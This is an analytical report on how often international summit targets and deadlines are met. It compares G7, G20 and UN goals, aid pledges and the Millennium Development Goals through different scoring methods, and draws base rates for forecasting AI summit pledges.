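# How often summit targets and deadlines are met, and what this implies for AI pledges

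## What is a summit target, and when has it been met?

A summit target is a promise with a number, a date or both that governments or companies announce at a high-level international meeting. Examples include a sum of aid by 2010, a cut in emissions by 2030, or a treaty by the end of next year. Governments have set such targets for trade, hunger, disease and climate, and artificial intelligence (AI) has had its own series of summits since 2023. Researchers have checked whether many of the older promises were kept. Their published success rates range from a few per cent to over 90 per cent, largely because they count different promises by different rules.

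### Who makes the promises, and what binds them

The G7, a yearly meeting of seven rich democracies and the European Union, began at Rambouillet in France in 1975. It has "no legal existence" and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), so the country that holds the presidency organises it. The G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, is just as informal. University of Toronto researchers who track both groups class them as "soft law" institutions in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), meaning that their leaders bind themselves politically but not legally. The G8 (the G7 plus Russia, a member at the time) promised large increases in aid at Gleneagles in Scotland in 2005, but this gave nobody a right to sue for the money,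 as the Law Gazette pointed out in 2007. By then, charities such as Oxfam believed that the donors were behind.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) rests on treaties, so its meetings have a stronger legal basis. Its highest decision-making body, the Ministerial Conference, meets every two years and can end without agreement. The March 2026 session in Cameroon closed without an overall declaration (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). Even when ministers do adopt a declaration, its legal force is uncertain. *The Legal Status of the Doha Declarations* (Charnovitz, 2002) examines two texts from the 2001 conference in Qatar and concludes that lawyers could read them either as political statements, like the G7's, or as part of the WTO's own decision-making.

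United Nations conferences produce both political texts and treaties, and a treaty can contain a number without obliging anyone to reach it. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice distinguished two kinds of obligation. Under an obligation of result, a state must achieve a particular outcome. Under an obligation of conduct, it must use its best efforts, and it does no legal wrong if it takes every measure at its disposal and still falls short. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed states binding emissions numbers for 2008 to 2012, so missing one may be a breach in itself. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each party to file a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. Filing is an obligation of result. Reaching the numbers in the plan is an obligation of conduct, "not a guarantee", although the Court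 added that the plan must reflect the party's highest possible ambition and that the standard of effort is stringent.

AI summits tend to produce soft commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists four summits, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and describes the last as having few binding commitments. In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), 87 countries and two international organisations endorsed initiatives that were nearly all labelled voluntary, and set no numerical targets or deadlines.

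Most G7 promises have no deadline either. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counted 172 commitments from the June 2026 summit in France. Eight had a precise deadline, five within a year and three later, up to 2030. The other 164 still count as commitments because Kirton, Kokotsis and Malleson (2003), in *G7/8 Summit Commitments, 1975–2006*, define a commitment as a specific, public statement of intended future action, with or without a timetable. Graders can assess whether governments acted on those 164, but not whether they did so on time.

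### Four kinds of promise

An outcome target is a promise about a real-world result. In 2000 the G8 leaders pledged to work with others to cut the number of young people with HIV by 25 per cent by 2010, and to halve tuberculosis deaths by the same year. Governments can pay for clinics and drugs, but the result also depends on patients, doctors, local wars and the disease itself.

A money target is a promise to provide a stated sum by a stated date, such as the Gleneagles pledge to raise yearly aid to Africa by $25 billion between 2004 and 2010. Governments control their budgets, which ought to make money targets easier to keep, but the wording can weaken the commitment. At Kananaskis in Canada in 2002, the G8 promised to raise "up to $20 billion" over ten years against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. On a literal reading, any smaller sum would meet that target.

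An action pledge is a promise to do something within the promiser's own control, such as signing a treaty or publishing a document. A negotiation deadline is the date by which parties say they will finish agreeing a text. The Doha Round of trade talks, which began in 2001, had a deadline of 1 January 2005. After that date passed, the WTO gave the end of 2006 as the new, unofficial deadline. A government needs the agreement of others to meet a negotiation deadline, and under a consensus rule any one of them can block it.

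These kinds of promise can overlap. The Global Governance Program notes that the goal in one promise can be the means in another, since leaders may treat lower emissions as the aim or as a way to slow climate change. A workable test is how much of the result depends on people who never made the promise. By that test, an NDC contains two promises. Filing it by the due date is an action pledge, while the emissions figure in it is an outcome target. A government can therefore file every NDC on time and still have a poor record of cutting emissions.

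### Four verdicts on one invented promise

Suppose a group of countries emits 100 units of a pollutant in 2020, and its leaders promise to cut this to 80 by 2030. Emissions are 88 units in 2030 and reach 80 in 2033.

The leaders missed their target on the date they had chosen. They had promised a cut of 20 units and delivered 12, or 60 per cent. They did not complete the full cut until three years later. All three statements are true, and a critic, a minister and a historian would probably each pick a different one.

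A promise can get one of four verdicts. It is met on time if the promisers deliver all of it by its own deadline, and met late if they deliver all of it afterwards. It is partly met if they have delivered only some of the promised change, and not met if they have delivered none.

| Emissions, starting from 100 | Share of the cut delivered by 2030 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80 in 2030 | 100% | Met on time |
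| 88 in 2030, 80 in 2033 | 60% | Partly met if judged in 2030; met late if judged in 2033 |
| 88 in 2030 and ever after | 60% | Partly met |
| 100 in 2030 and ever after | 0% | Not met |

The second row has two verdicts because a verdict can change over time, so each one needs a date. Only the promise in the top row counts towards the on-time rate, the share of promises fully met by their deadlines. Suppose governments made ten promises, met three on time and four late, partly met two, and did nothing about the last. The on-time rate is 30 per cent. Counting late delivery as success gives 70 per cent, and counting any progress gives 90.

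Partial delivery is a useful measure for money and emissions targets. It is less useful for a treaty text, which the parties have either agreed or not, so for negotiation deadlines the length of the delay is usually more informative than the share delivered.

### Baseline, denominator and judge

The baseline is the starting level or year from which a promised change is measured. Suppose the invented governments had emitted 110 units in 2015 and had promised "a 20 per cent cut by 2030" without naming a starting year. Twenty per cent below 110 is 88, so with a 2015 baseline the same 88 units would meet the target in full.

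In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, UN member states promised to halve, by 2015, the proportion of people living on less than a dollar a day. In *The First UN Millennium Development Goal*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2003) worked out what different readings of that promise required, starting from the 1,170 million people then counted as extremely poor.

| Reading of the promise | Extremely poor people allowed in 2015 | Cut required after 2000 |
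|---|---|---|
| Halve the number, from 2000 | 585 million | 585 million |
| Halve the share of world population, from 2000 | 694 million | 476 million |
| Halve the share of world population, from 1990 | 883 million | 287 million |
| Halve the share of developing countries' population, from 1990 | 937 million | 233 million |

The UN tracked progress on the last reading, which requires cutting the number of poor people by about 20 per cent. (Pogge's published article, *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal* (2004), used different counts and got 19 per cent.) Moving the baseline back to 1990 brought in China's gains during the 1990s. Because of those gains, the East Asia and Pacific region had already halved its poverty rate by 1999, a year before governments made the promise. It is reasonable to use a proportion, since a country that halves its poverty rate while its population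 grows has made real progress. The backdated start is harder to defend, because the promise was about what governments would do next.

Pogge's last step changes the denominator from all people to people in developing countries. Success rates also depend on what is counted. Governments at the 1996 World Food Summit pledged to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015, while the Millennium goals included halving the proportion. *The state of food insecurity in the world 2015* (2015), from the UN's agricultural development fund, IFAD, compares the two targets. *Seventy-two countries achieve the MDG target to halve proportion of hungry people* (2015), from the UN's food agency, the FAO, covers 129 countries. Of these, 72 (56 per cent) halved the proportion or brought it below 5 per cent, but only 29 (22 per cent) also halved the number. Twelve of the 72 had kept hunger below 5 per cent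 throughout. Excluding them from both the successes and the total lowers the success rate from 56 to 51 per cent.

The result changes again if the developing regions are counted as one case, because together they missed the target. Their hunger rate fell from 23.3 per cent in 1990–92 to a projected 12.9 per cent in 2014–16. The target was about 11.7 per cent, so they achieved 89 per cent of the promised cut.

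Whether a target has been met also depends on who judges it. The UN announced that the world had reached the poverty half of the goal in 2010, five years early, but the anthropologist Jason Hickel disputes this in *The True Extent of Global Poverty and Hunger*. Pogge had already criticised the World Bank's poverty line, which stood at $1.08 a day in 1993 American prices, while the US Department of Agriculture estimated that the cheapest adequate home cooking cost about $3. The choice of line also affected whether poverty appeared to be rising or falling. Between 1987 and 1998, on the Bank's own figures, the number of people below its line fell by 0.7 per cent, while the number living on less than twice that amount rose by 10.3 per cent. Those figures stop in 1998, so they cannot show what had happened by 2015.

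Judges also differ in what they examine. In the invented example, a statistician would record 88 units as a miss, while an international court applying the Paris rules would ask how hard the governments had tried. The Toronto graders mostly score what each government did in the year or so between one summit and the next, so a government on course in 2027 could earn full marks for a target due in 2030. They may also give credit where a government fulfils a promise by chance. The on-time rate does the same, because it measures whether the promised thing happened, not whether the promise caused it.

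### Why a forecaster starts with past cases

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of past cases chosen as comparable, called the reference class. Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim being true. If the ten invented promises are the reference class, the base rate for meeting them on time is 30 per cent, so a forecaster who knows nothing more about an eleventh promise should start with a credence of about 30 per cent that governments will meet it on time.

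The base rate is a better starting point than the details of a new promise, such as an agreed text, a host who calls it historic, and often a plan. Promises that later failed had these too, so they don't help distinguish promises that will be kept from those that won't. The Doha Round, for example, began with a full work programme and a firm end date. The record of past cases, by contrast, already includes the effects of elections, recessions and walkouts that nobody could have foreseen on the day of the announcement. After starting from the base rate, the forecaster can raise or lower the credence using facts that do distinguish cases, such as a law already passed or money already in a budget.

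Rapson and Kirton (2024) come close to this approach in their work on the G7 and G20. Certain features, such as more binding language, tend to accompany better compliance, but Rapson and Kirton doubt that summit hosts can gain much by copying them, since outside events largely drive compliance. They suggest using the accumulated data to predict which members are likely to fall short, and directing help to those members.

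Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Suppose several AI companies promise to publish a safety document before the next summit. The record of poverty goals is a poor guide, because those goals depend on harvests and economic growth, and publishing a document does not. Action pledges due within a year are much closer, but there may be too few of them to trust. The Evian summit produced only five promises of any kind due that soon. A broader class would have more cases, but they would be less alike. Forecasters can try several classes and see how much the estimate changes, as long as they choose the classes before looking at the results, since otherwise they could find one to support almost any number.

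## How often do G7 and G20 leaders keep their promises?

Economists who scored the G7's early promises found that its leaders delivered about a third of what they promised. The Toronto researchers, who have graded G7 promises every year since 1996, put the long-run average at 78 per cent. The two teams picked different promises and asked different questions about them, and neither set out to measure how often leaders kept their promises on time.

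### Change achieved, divided by change promised

The economists von Furstenberg and Daniels, in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (1992), found 209 measurable promises in the economic declarations of the first 15 summits, from 1975 to 1989. They scored each promise by dividing the actual change by the promised change. In their example, a country promises to raise its growth rate from 3 to 5 per cent. Growth of 4 per cent scores 0.5, growth of 3 per cent scores 0, and growth of 2 per cent scores −0.5. Scores cannot exceed 1, however large the overshoot, or fall below −1. They did not adjust scores for unforeseen recessions, because they assumed that leaders knew the risks when they made the promise.

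The average was 0.317, which Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, took to mean that leaders delivered roughly one-third of what they promised.

| Subject | Promises | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| International trade | 7 | 0.758 |
| Energy | 25 | 0.668 |
| Economic growth | 18 | 0.432 |
| Composition of demand | 7 | 0.268 |
| Interest rates | 21 | 0.266 |
| Aid and schedules | 5 | 0.265 |
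| Government budgets | 40 | 0.263 |
| Inflation | 84 | 0.222 |
| Exchange rates | 2 | −0.720 |
| All promises | 209 | 0.317 |

Inflation promises make up 40 per cent of the list and pull the average down. Without them, the average is 0.381. Without the energy promises, the only large group that leaders mostly kept, it is 0.269. The two exchange-rate promises are too few to support much of a conclusion. Results also varied sharply between years, with 0.86 for the 1987 Venice summit and −0.45 for Toronto in 1988. The ten promises to take a specific policy measure scored 0.278, slightly below the rest. These results therefore don't suggest that leaders did better on things they controlled, though ten cases are too few to be sure.

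The average should have been close to 0 if the promises had carried no information, but it was more than four times its standard error, so they did carry some. Von Furstenberg and Daniels would not say whether the leaders had caused the changes or had only predicted them well.

Leaders kept at most about half of these promises in full and on time. The average score of a third is not the share of promises kept, because a promise can score 0.5 and still have missed its target. The limit of about half comes from the scores' average and their standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.688, using Cantelli's inequality, a theorem that limits how many values can lie far above an average. The true share was almost certainly lower, because it could reach the limit only if every other promise earned the same negative score.

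### Grading what governments did

For each promise, the G7 Research Group in Toronto gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or action against the promise. It averages the grades and converts the result to a percentage, so that +1 becomes 100 per cent, 0 becomes 50 and −1 becomes 0.

For the latest full cycle, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) grades 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025, based on what the seven countries and the European Union did up to 1 June 2026. The average score was +0.61, or 80 per cent. Of the 160 grades, 106 were full compliance, 45 partial and 9 non-compliance, so the success rate is 66 per cent if only full compliance counts and 94 per cent if partial compliance counts too.

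| Way of counting the 2025 grades | Result |
|---|---|
| Average compliance score | 80% |
| Share of the 160 grades that are full compliance | 66% |
| Share of the 20 promises on which all eight members earned full compliance | 20% |

The four promises in the bottom row concern biodiversity, investment in quantum technology, border management and infrastructure. On biodiversity, the leaders promised to take "actions that support biological diversity", which a government can do by funding almost any conservation programme. None of the 20 promises contains a quantity, and only one has a deadline. It is a promise to align with commitments to halt and reverse deforestation by 2030, and four members already have full marks for it.

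One promise on the list does name a specific product, a roadmap for critical minerals markets that would set minimum standards. That promise got the lowest score of the 20, −0.38, and no member earned a full compliance rating.

The 2024 promises were a little more concrete. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave an average score of 92 per cent for 20 promises. Three of them had numbers or dates still ahead: about $50 billion in loans for Ukraine by the end of 2024 (scored at 100 per cent), up to $600 billion for infrastructure by 2027 (94 per cent), and a largely carbon-free power sector by 2035 (94 per cent). Only the Ukraine loans were due before grading ended in May 2025, so only their score comes close to showing whether a promise was kept on time. All eight members also earned full marks for their commitment to a two-state solution for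 Israel and Palestine, although no such settlement existed.

The long-run figure of 78 per cent comes from Kirton, who directs the group. It is the average for 800 graded promises from 1975 to 2025, about a tenth of the roughly 7,800 that leaders made in that time. Counting each year equally lowers the average to 71 per cent, because it gives more weight to the early years. The group has grades for only about three dozen promises from 1975 to 1995, largely on climate change, and most of those grades are very low.

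### Putting both on one scale

Adding 1 to a score between −1 and 1 and halving the result gives a Toronto percentage. The 1975–89 average of 0.317 becomes 66 per cent, which is 12 points below the other average of 78 per cent (a score of +0.56).

Kokotsis and Daniels warned against direct comparison, because the Toronto graders use only three values while von Furstenberg and Daniels also used every value in between. A larger problem is that the two scales treat inaction differently. A government that does nothing scores 0 from von Furstenberg and Daniels, which converts to 50 per cent, but would score −1 from the Toronto graders, which converts to 0 per cent. A Toronto percentage is therefore closer to a plain "share delivered" than the conversion implies, and a reader who takes it that way should compare 78 per cent with 32 per cent. The gap between the two records is somewhere between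 12 and 46 points, depending on whether a zero from von Furstenberg and Daniels counts as 50 per cent or 0 per cent.

The choice of promises also affects the score. Kirton lists Toronto scores for 21 promises made between 1975 and 1989, which average 47 per cent. The score for the 209 economic promises from the same 15 summits converts to 66 per cent. Because two samples from the same period differ by 19 points, a rise from 66 to 78 is hard to treat as proof that leaders have become more reliable.

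The country rankings from 1975–89 and 2025 are fairly similar, even though they used different rules and are more than three decades apart. In 1975–89 Britain (0.411) and Canada (0.391) had the best scores, and Japan (0.269) and France (0.239) the worst. In the 2025 grades the European Union, Canada and Britain lead, France ties with the United States for second-last place, and Japan is last. Von Furstenberg and Daniels advised against making much of small differences between countries, and no single country's average in their 1975–89 table differs conclusively from zero.

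### Do easy promises explain the high grades?

High grades could mean that leaders have learned to promise less. *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) tested this by sorting promises by their verbs. A promise has high ambition if members say they will do more than before, with verbs such as "adopt", "implement", "enhance" or "promote". It has low ambition if they promise no more than before ("continue", "reaffirm", "sustain", "support") or only to "develop a roadmap". By this rule, 14 of the 15 promises from the first summit in 1975 had high ambition, compared with 65 of 128 in 1996 and 12 of the 20 graded promises in 2025.

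Ambition fell, but the ambitious promises scored higher. Among 21 graded promises from the 1996 summit in Lyon, the 12 ambitious ones averaged 78 per cent and the other nine averaged 60 per cent. For 2025, Kirton gives 78 per cent for high-ambition promises and 35 per cent for low-ambition ones, using grades up to December of that year.

Kirton's 35 per cent for the eight less ambitious promises cannot be the members' compliance. The average for all 20 promises at that point was 75 per cent, but 12 promises at 78 per cent and eight at 35 would average 61. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the separate grades. Sorted by Kirton's verbs, they average 78 per cent for the 12 ambitious promises and 71 per cent for the other eight. Half of 71 is about 35, and Kirton reports 61 per cent as the summit's "ambition-adjusted" score. He most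 likely halved the low-ambition grades as a penalty and then reported the result as compliance.

That leaves a gap of seven points, which is fragile because it comes entirely from the minerals roadmap. The verb rule puts the roadmap in the low-ambition group, and without the roadmap both groups average 78 per cent. On the final grades from June 2026, the gap is ten points (84 against 74), or four without the roadmap. *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, a 2026 collection that Kirton co-edited, gives a similarly small difference for energy promises, with 86 per cent for high ambition and 81 for low.

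So the verbs do not explain the high grades. But they are a weak measure of ambition, because they show only whether leaders promised to do more, not how much more. A promise to "promote" investment in quantum science counts as ambitious, though a single new grant might satisfy it. The older economic promises allow a better test of how much leaders promised. Kokotsis and Daniels describe a follow-up study in which von Furstenberg and Daniels compared summit promises with forecasts that the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, had made at about the same time. A promise that only matches the forecast requires no extra effort. Von Furstenberg and Daniels concluded that the leaders had promised real change and delivered a small part of it. That contradicts a summit negotiator who claimed in 1997 that summits tend to "under-promise and over-deliver".

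### The grades on digital and AI promises

*G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (Scott, 2026) counts 332 G7 promises on these subjects. The first promises on AI date from 2018. At the 2025 summit, leaders made a record 70 promises on these subjects, about two-thirds of them on AI. A year later at Evian, they made none on AI in general, only ten on protecting children online.

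Graders have assessed 22 of the 332 promises, and Scott puts their average score at 74 per cent, just under the G7's overall 78. The true average is probably a few points higher, because the averages she lists for the eight members work out at 77 per cent. Her lowest yearly average is 72 per cent and three years are at 94 or above, so the average across all 22 promises must be above 74.

Six of the promises graded for 2025 were digital. Compliance with them averaged 83 per cent in December 2025 and 91 per cent in the final grades. Three promises from the 2024 and 2025 lists concern AI itself: to make sure that it fosters equal opportunities at work, to sustain investment in helping small firms adopt it, and to use it in energy systems. Across these three, members earned 19 grades of full compliance, five of partial compliance and none of failure. That is a good record, but it covers only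 two of the 47 or so promises that leaders made on AI in 2025. G7 governments evidently do something about AI after they promise to, but none of the three promises included a number or a date, so the grades don't show whether governments meet specific targets or deadlines.

### Gleneagles, from grade to money

The 2005 Gleneagles pledge is more useful for that question because it set an amount and a deadline, and the Toronto group graded it years before that deadline. The extra $25 billion a year for Africa was part of a rise of around $50 billion a year for all developing countries by 2010, according to an OECD estimate that also covered other donors.

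Eleven months later the G8 Research Group's *Official Development Assistance* (2006) gave the pledge an average score of +0.22, or 61 per cent. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the European Union earned full compliance, the United States partial, and Italy, Japan and Russia none. The graders relied on budgets and statements, since the money was not yet due. Germany earned +1 because its aid had reached 0.35 per cent of national income and its government had reaffirmed its target of 0.51 per cent by 2010, but its aid was only 0.38 per cent that year. The grades for Britain and Italy were better guides to the outcome. Britain reached the 0.56 per cent it had promised for 2010. Italy, which got −1 despite nearly doubling its aid in a year, fell well short of its promise.

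According to OECD figures reported in The Hindu in 2011, Africa had received only $11 billion of the extra $25 billion it had been promised, and total aid was $19 billion short of the promised increase. Lower national incomes due to the financial crisis accounted for only a little over $1 billion of that gap. The OECD attributed the remaining $18 billion to donors that had not kept their commitments.

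The G8's own *Deauville Accountability Report* (2011) gave a more flattering account. It said that aid from all the main OECD donors had risen by $48.9 billion since 2004, and put the shortfall from the $50 billion pledge at $1.27 billion. These figures are in current dollars, which include inflation and exchange-rate movements. The G8's text, as quoted in the Mail & Guardian, also gave the $19 billion shortfall in constant dollars. The same article quoted Max Lawson of Oxfam, who said that the G8 had "cooked the books". Both shortfalls are arithmetically correct, and the pledge named no price year, but constant dollars are the fairer measure because an increase that only matches inflation buys nothing extra for the countries receiving the aid.

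| Measure of the Gleneagles pledge | Date of the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto compliance score | June 2006 | 61% |
| Share of the extra money for Africa delivered | 2010 | 44% |
| Share of the total increase delivered, constant dollars | 2010 | 62% |
| Share of the total increase delivered, current dollars | 2010 | 97% |

None of these figures reaches 100 per cent, so the pledge was partly met at its deadline and adds nothing to the on-time rate.

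After publicly failing to meet their aid commitments by the deadline, the leaders reaffirmed them at Deauville, France, in 2011 without naming a sum. The G8 Research Group's *Official Development Assistance* (2012) graded the new promise at +0.44, twice the score of the original, though the nine grades printed beside that figure average +0.56. Germany got a 0, for work in progress, although the graders noted that it had missed its 2010 target. Under their own scoring rule, a member had to have met its 2010 goal to earn even a 0.

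### The G20's Brisbane goals

The G20 has set a few numeric goals of its own, including two at its 2014 summit in Brisbane, Australia. One was to make the members' combined economies at least 2 per cent larger by 2018 than they would have been under existing policies. That baseline is a forecast. Suppose forecasters expected output to grow from 100 to 120 by 2018, which would put the target at a little over 122, but output reached only 118. A critic would say the G20 had clearly missed its goal. A minister could reply that output would have been 115 without the new policies, so the leaders had added more than 2 per cent. Nobody can observe what output would have been without those policies, so whether the goal was met depends on which forecast is used, and a minister and a critic will seldom choose the same one.

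The other goal was to cut the gap between men's and women's participation in the labour force by 25 per cent by 2025, with the aim of bringing 100 million more women into work. Both parts are measurable, but counts of progress on the gap differ depending on the starting year. The Center for Global Development's *Closing Gaps, Opening Opportunities* (2025) covers the 19 individual member countries up to 2024, a year before the deadline. Nine of them (47 per cent) had closed a quarter of the gap since 2012, the year of the data that leaders used to set the goal. Six (32 per cent) had done so since 2014, when leaders announced it.

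China is among the nine, although its women's participation fell slightly. The gap narrowed by 26 per cent because men's participation fell by more. Leaving China out of the successes gives eight of 19. None of the other ten countries was close, with Brazil the nearest at 16.6 per cent.

The South African newspaper George Herald, covering a meeting of G20 labour ministers in July 2025, reported instead that only Australia had reached the goal and that about half the members were on track. It did not explain its method. Rounding or slightly older data cannot account for the difference, because the Center's figures show the gap shrinking by 48.6 per cent in Japan and 46.4 per cent in Britain, well past the goal. The Center also links to its data, so nine of 19 is the better number, as long as the baseline is stated.

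The G20 aimed to bring 100 million more women into the labour force. The Center for Global Development found that about 103 million more women aged 15 and over joined between 2012 and 2023, excluding China and Saudi Arabia, which lacked data. Among women aged 15 to 64, the figure was 93 million. Nearly half of the 103 million were in India, where the whole labour force grew by more than 112 million, so population growth probably explains much of the increase. The G20 therefore reached 100 million only if women aged 65 and over are counted, and most of its members, including India, missed the 25 per cent goal that was meant to produce the increase.

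At the July 2025 meeting, the ministers extended the goal, and members are now meant to cut the gap by 25 per cent by 2030. The baseline is again 2012, according to the George Herald, so by the Center's count nine countries had met the new target before the ministers adopted it.

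## How often are world development goals met on time?

Governments meeting at the United Nations (UN) have set about 50 goals for the developing world since 1960, covering economic growth, schooling, disease, clean water and aid. Most are targets for outcomes rather than government effort, so statistics can usually show whether the world reached them. One reviewer found that the world had at least partly achieved the "vast majority". About 5 per cent of the goals were met in full by their deadlines.

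### Jolly's four categories

Richard Jolly wrote *Global Development Goals* (2004) to correct the belief that governments agree to such goals easily and seldom achieve them. Jolly is a development economist who co-directed the UN's intellectual history project and chaired the council that followed up its water goals. He sorted the goals into four groups.

| Category | Jolly's rule | Entries |
|---|---|---|
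| Largely achieved | Developing countries reached the goal as a group, and so did a large majority of them individually | 8 |
| Considerably achieved | The group reached or nearly reached it, as did about half to two-thirds of the countries | 8 |
| Partly achieved | Real progress, with perhaps a quarter or a third of countries reaching or nearly reaching it | 3 |
| Failed | Little or no progress | 6 |

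Jolly gave no totals, but his lists contain 25 entries, and 19 of them (76 per cent) are in the top three groups. He sorted them partly by judgement, giving extra weight to countries that had improved substantially without reaching the goal. He acknowledged that no goal had been reached by its date in every developing country.

The 76 per cent is probably too high even by his own rules, because his lists omit several goals that the world clearly missed. Governments promised in 1990 to immunise 90 per cent of one-year-olds by 2000, but measles vaccine coverage fell from 74 to 72 per cent. They promised to cut measles cases by 90 per cent by 1995, but reported cases were down only 40 per cent by 1999. They also aimed to reduce anaemia among women by a third, but it changed little. All three goals appear in the article's appendix, but in none of the four groups.

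### The same goals by number and date

The appendix, compiled by the researcher Merja Jutila, has 52 rows, each giving a goal's promise, target date and result. Ten rows can't be used, because three have no date beyond "as soon as possible", one repeats the polio goal, two contain no number, and four have no result that can be compared with the promise. That leaves 42.

Developing countries met two of the 42 goals (5 per cent) on time. Their economies grew by an average of 5.5 per cent a year in the 1960s, against a goal of 5 per cent. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that they halved child deaths from diarrhoea and cut cases by a quarter in the 1990s.

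Smallpox eradication is the only clear case of a goal that was met late. WHO launched its ten-year eradication programme in January 1967, and the last case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the deadline. The other 39 goals were missed by very different margins. Economic growth in the 1970s averaged 5.6 per cent against a goal of 6 per cent, whereas maternal mortality fell by 7 per cent in the 1990s against a goal of 50 per cent.

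The eight goals that Jolly considered largely achieved look rather different under these rules.

| Goal | Deadline | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve child deaths from diarrhoea, cut cases by a quarter | 2000 | Achieved, on WHO estimates | Met on time |
| Eradicate smallpox | Ten years from 1967 | Last case in October 1977 | Met late |
| Immunise 80% of children | 1990 | 73–74% | Partly met |
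| Bring infant deaths below 120 per 1,000 births in the poorest countries | 2000 | 12 countries still short | Partly met |
| Eliminate guinea worm | 2000 | Cases down 88% | Partly met |
| Eradicate polio | 2000 | Cases down 99%, still endemic in ten countries in 2001 | Partly met |
| End colonial rule | None | 85 countries became independent | No verdict |
| Ratify the children's rights convention | "Earliest possible" | All but one country by 2000 | No verdict |

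Polio is the most generously scored goal. *Global Goals* (Jolly 2003), an earlier version of the article, counted eradication as largely achieved while noting that experts then expected it by 2006, six years late. Wild polio was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

The verdict on the immunisation goal changed years after the deadline. WHO and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, certified in the early 1990s that average coverage had reached the promised 80 per cent. Household surveys later proved more reliable than clinics' own records, and the estimates came down to 73 per cent for the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine and 74 per cent for measles. Coverage had been about 20 per cent in 1980, so countries missed the target but achieved roughly 90 per cent of the promised rise.

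Jolly listed the malnutrition goal as a one-third reduction that had been considerably achieved, but the appendix gives the promised reduction as one-half. The share of underweight children fell from 32 to 28 per cent, a quarter of the promised cut.

Jolly would object that strict scoring misses the point. He compared the immunisation campaign with the goal of safe water and sanitation for everyone by 1990, which virtually no country reached. He argued that more people gained access to water and sanitation in that decade than had ever had it before, yet critics called the effort a failure and praised the immunisation campaign. This was partly because the immunisation target was lower. WHO had wanted to promise immunisation for 100 per cent of children, but UNICEF persuaded it to accept 80. The same campaign would have looked much worse against WHO's original target.

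That is a good reason not to measure progress by the on-time rate. But a forecaster who wants to know whether a numerical target will be met by its deadline needs the 5 per cent figure, because Jolly's 76 per cent measures something else.

### The 0.7 per cent aid target

Jolly also judged the rich countries generously. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on each developed country to give at least 0.7 per cent of its national income in aid by the middle of the decade. Unlike the Gleneagles pledge, this money target is set as a share of income, so it grows with the donors' economies.

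In 1975 the 17 main donors gave an average of 0.36 per cent of national income in aid, and only Sweden and the Netherlands passed the 0.7 per cent target. In 1980 governments repeated the target, this time for 1985. By 1990 the average was 0.33 per cent and four countries were above the target.

Jolly conceded that average performance had slipped over 30 years, but he still classified the target as partly achieved because campaigners used it to press governments for more aid. He called this classification "generous and debatable", and it is hard to defend by his own rule, which requires a quarter or a third of countries to have reached or nearly reached the goal.

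The average has since fallen further. The OECD, in *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), put aid from its 34 donor countries at $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of their combined income. Reaching 0.7 per cent would have taken about $470 billion in total. Aid fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in a single year, the largest drop on record, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of the drop. In 2018 the OECD changed how it counts loans, so percentages from before and after are not strictly comparable, but the change added only 1.6 per cent to the 2025 total.

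Four countries exceeded the target in 2025: Norway (1.03 per cent), Luxembourg (0.99), Sweden (0.85) and Denmark (0.72). Four of 34 is 12 per cent, the same share as two of 17 in 1975. Excluding the United States, which has consistently refused to accept the target, the share is four of 33, still 12 per cent.

Global Policy Forum's *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow* notes that governments prominently recommitted to the 0.7 per cent target at a conference in Sevilla in 2025, the same year as the record fall in aid. The OECD expects aid to drop by a further 5.8 per cent in 2026.

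### The Millennium Development Goals

The UN turned the promises of its 2000 Millennium Declaration into eight goals, most of them due in 2015. The first seven contain 15 targets. The eighth, on partnership between rich and poor countries, is mostly too vague to score. Most of the results below come from the UN's final report, *The Millennium Development Goals Report 2015* (2015).

| Target, due in 2015 unless stated | Promised | Result | Verdict |
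|---|---|---|---|
| Halve extreme poverty | From 47% to 23.5% of people in developing regions | 14% | Met early |
| Decent work for all | Full employment | Share of working-age people in work fell from 62% to 60% | Not met |
| Halve hunger | From 23.3% to 11.7% | 12.9% | Partly met |
| Primary school for all | 100% | 91% enrolled, up from 83% in 2000 | Partly met |
| End the gender gap in schools, preferably by 2005 | No gap | Closed at the global level | Met |
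| Cut child mortality by two-thirds | From 90 to 30 deaths per 1,000 births | 43 | Partly met |
| Cut maternal mortality by three-quarters | From 380 to 95 deaths per 100,000 births | 210 in 2013 | Partly met |
| Reproductive health care for all | Everyone | Contraceptive use up from 55% to 64% of married women | Partly met |
| Halt and begin to reverse the spread of HIV | Any decline | New infections down 38% from 2001 to 2013 | Met |
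| HIV treatment for all who need it, by 2010 | Everyone | 13.6 million people on treatment in 2014 | Partly met |
| Halt and begin to reverse malaria and other major diseases | Any decline | Malaria rate down 37% since 2000 | Met |
| Reverse the loss of environmental resources | A reversal | Carbon dioxide emissions up about 50%, forests still shrinking | Not met |
| Slow the loss of biodiversity by 2010 | A significant slowdown | Species still declining in every group examined | Not met |
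| Halve the share of people without safe water and basic sanitation | Water from 24% to 12%, sanitation from 46% to 23% | Water 9%, sanitation 32% | Partly met |
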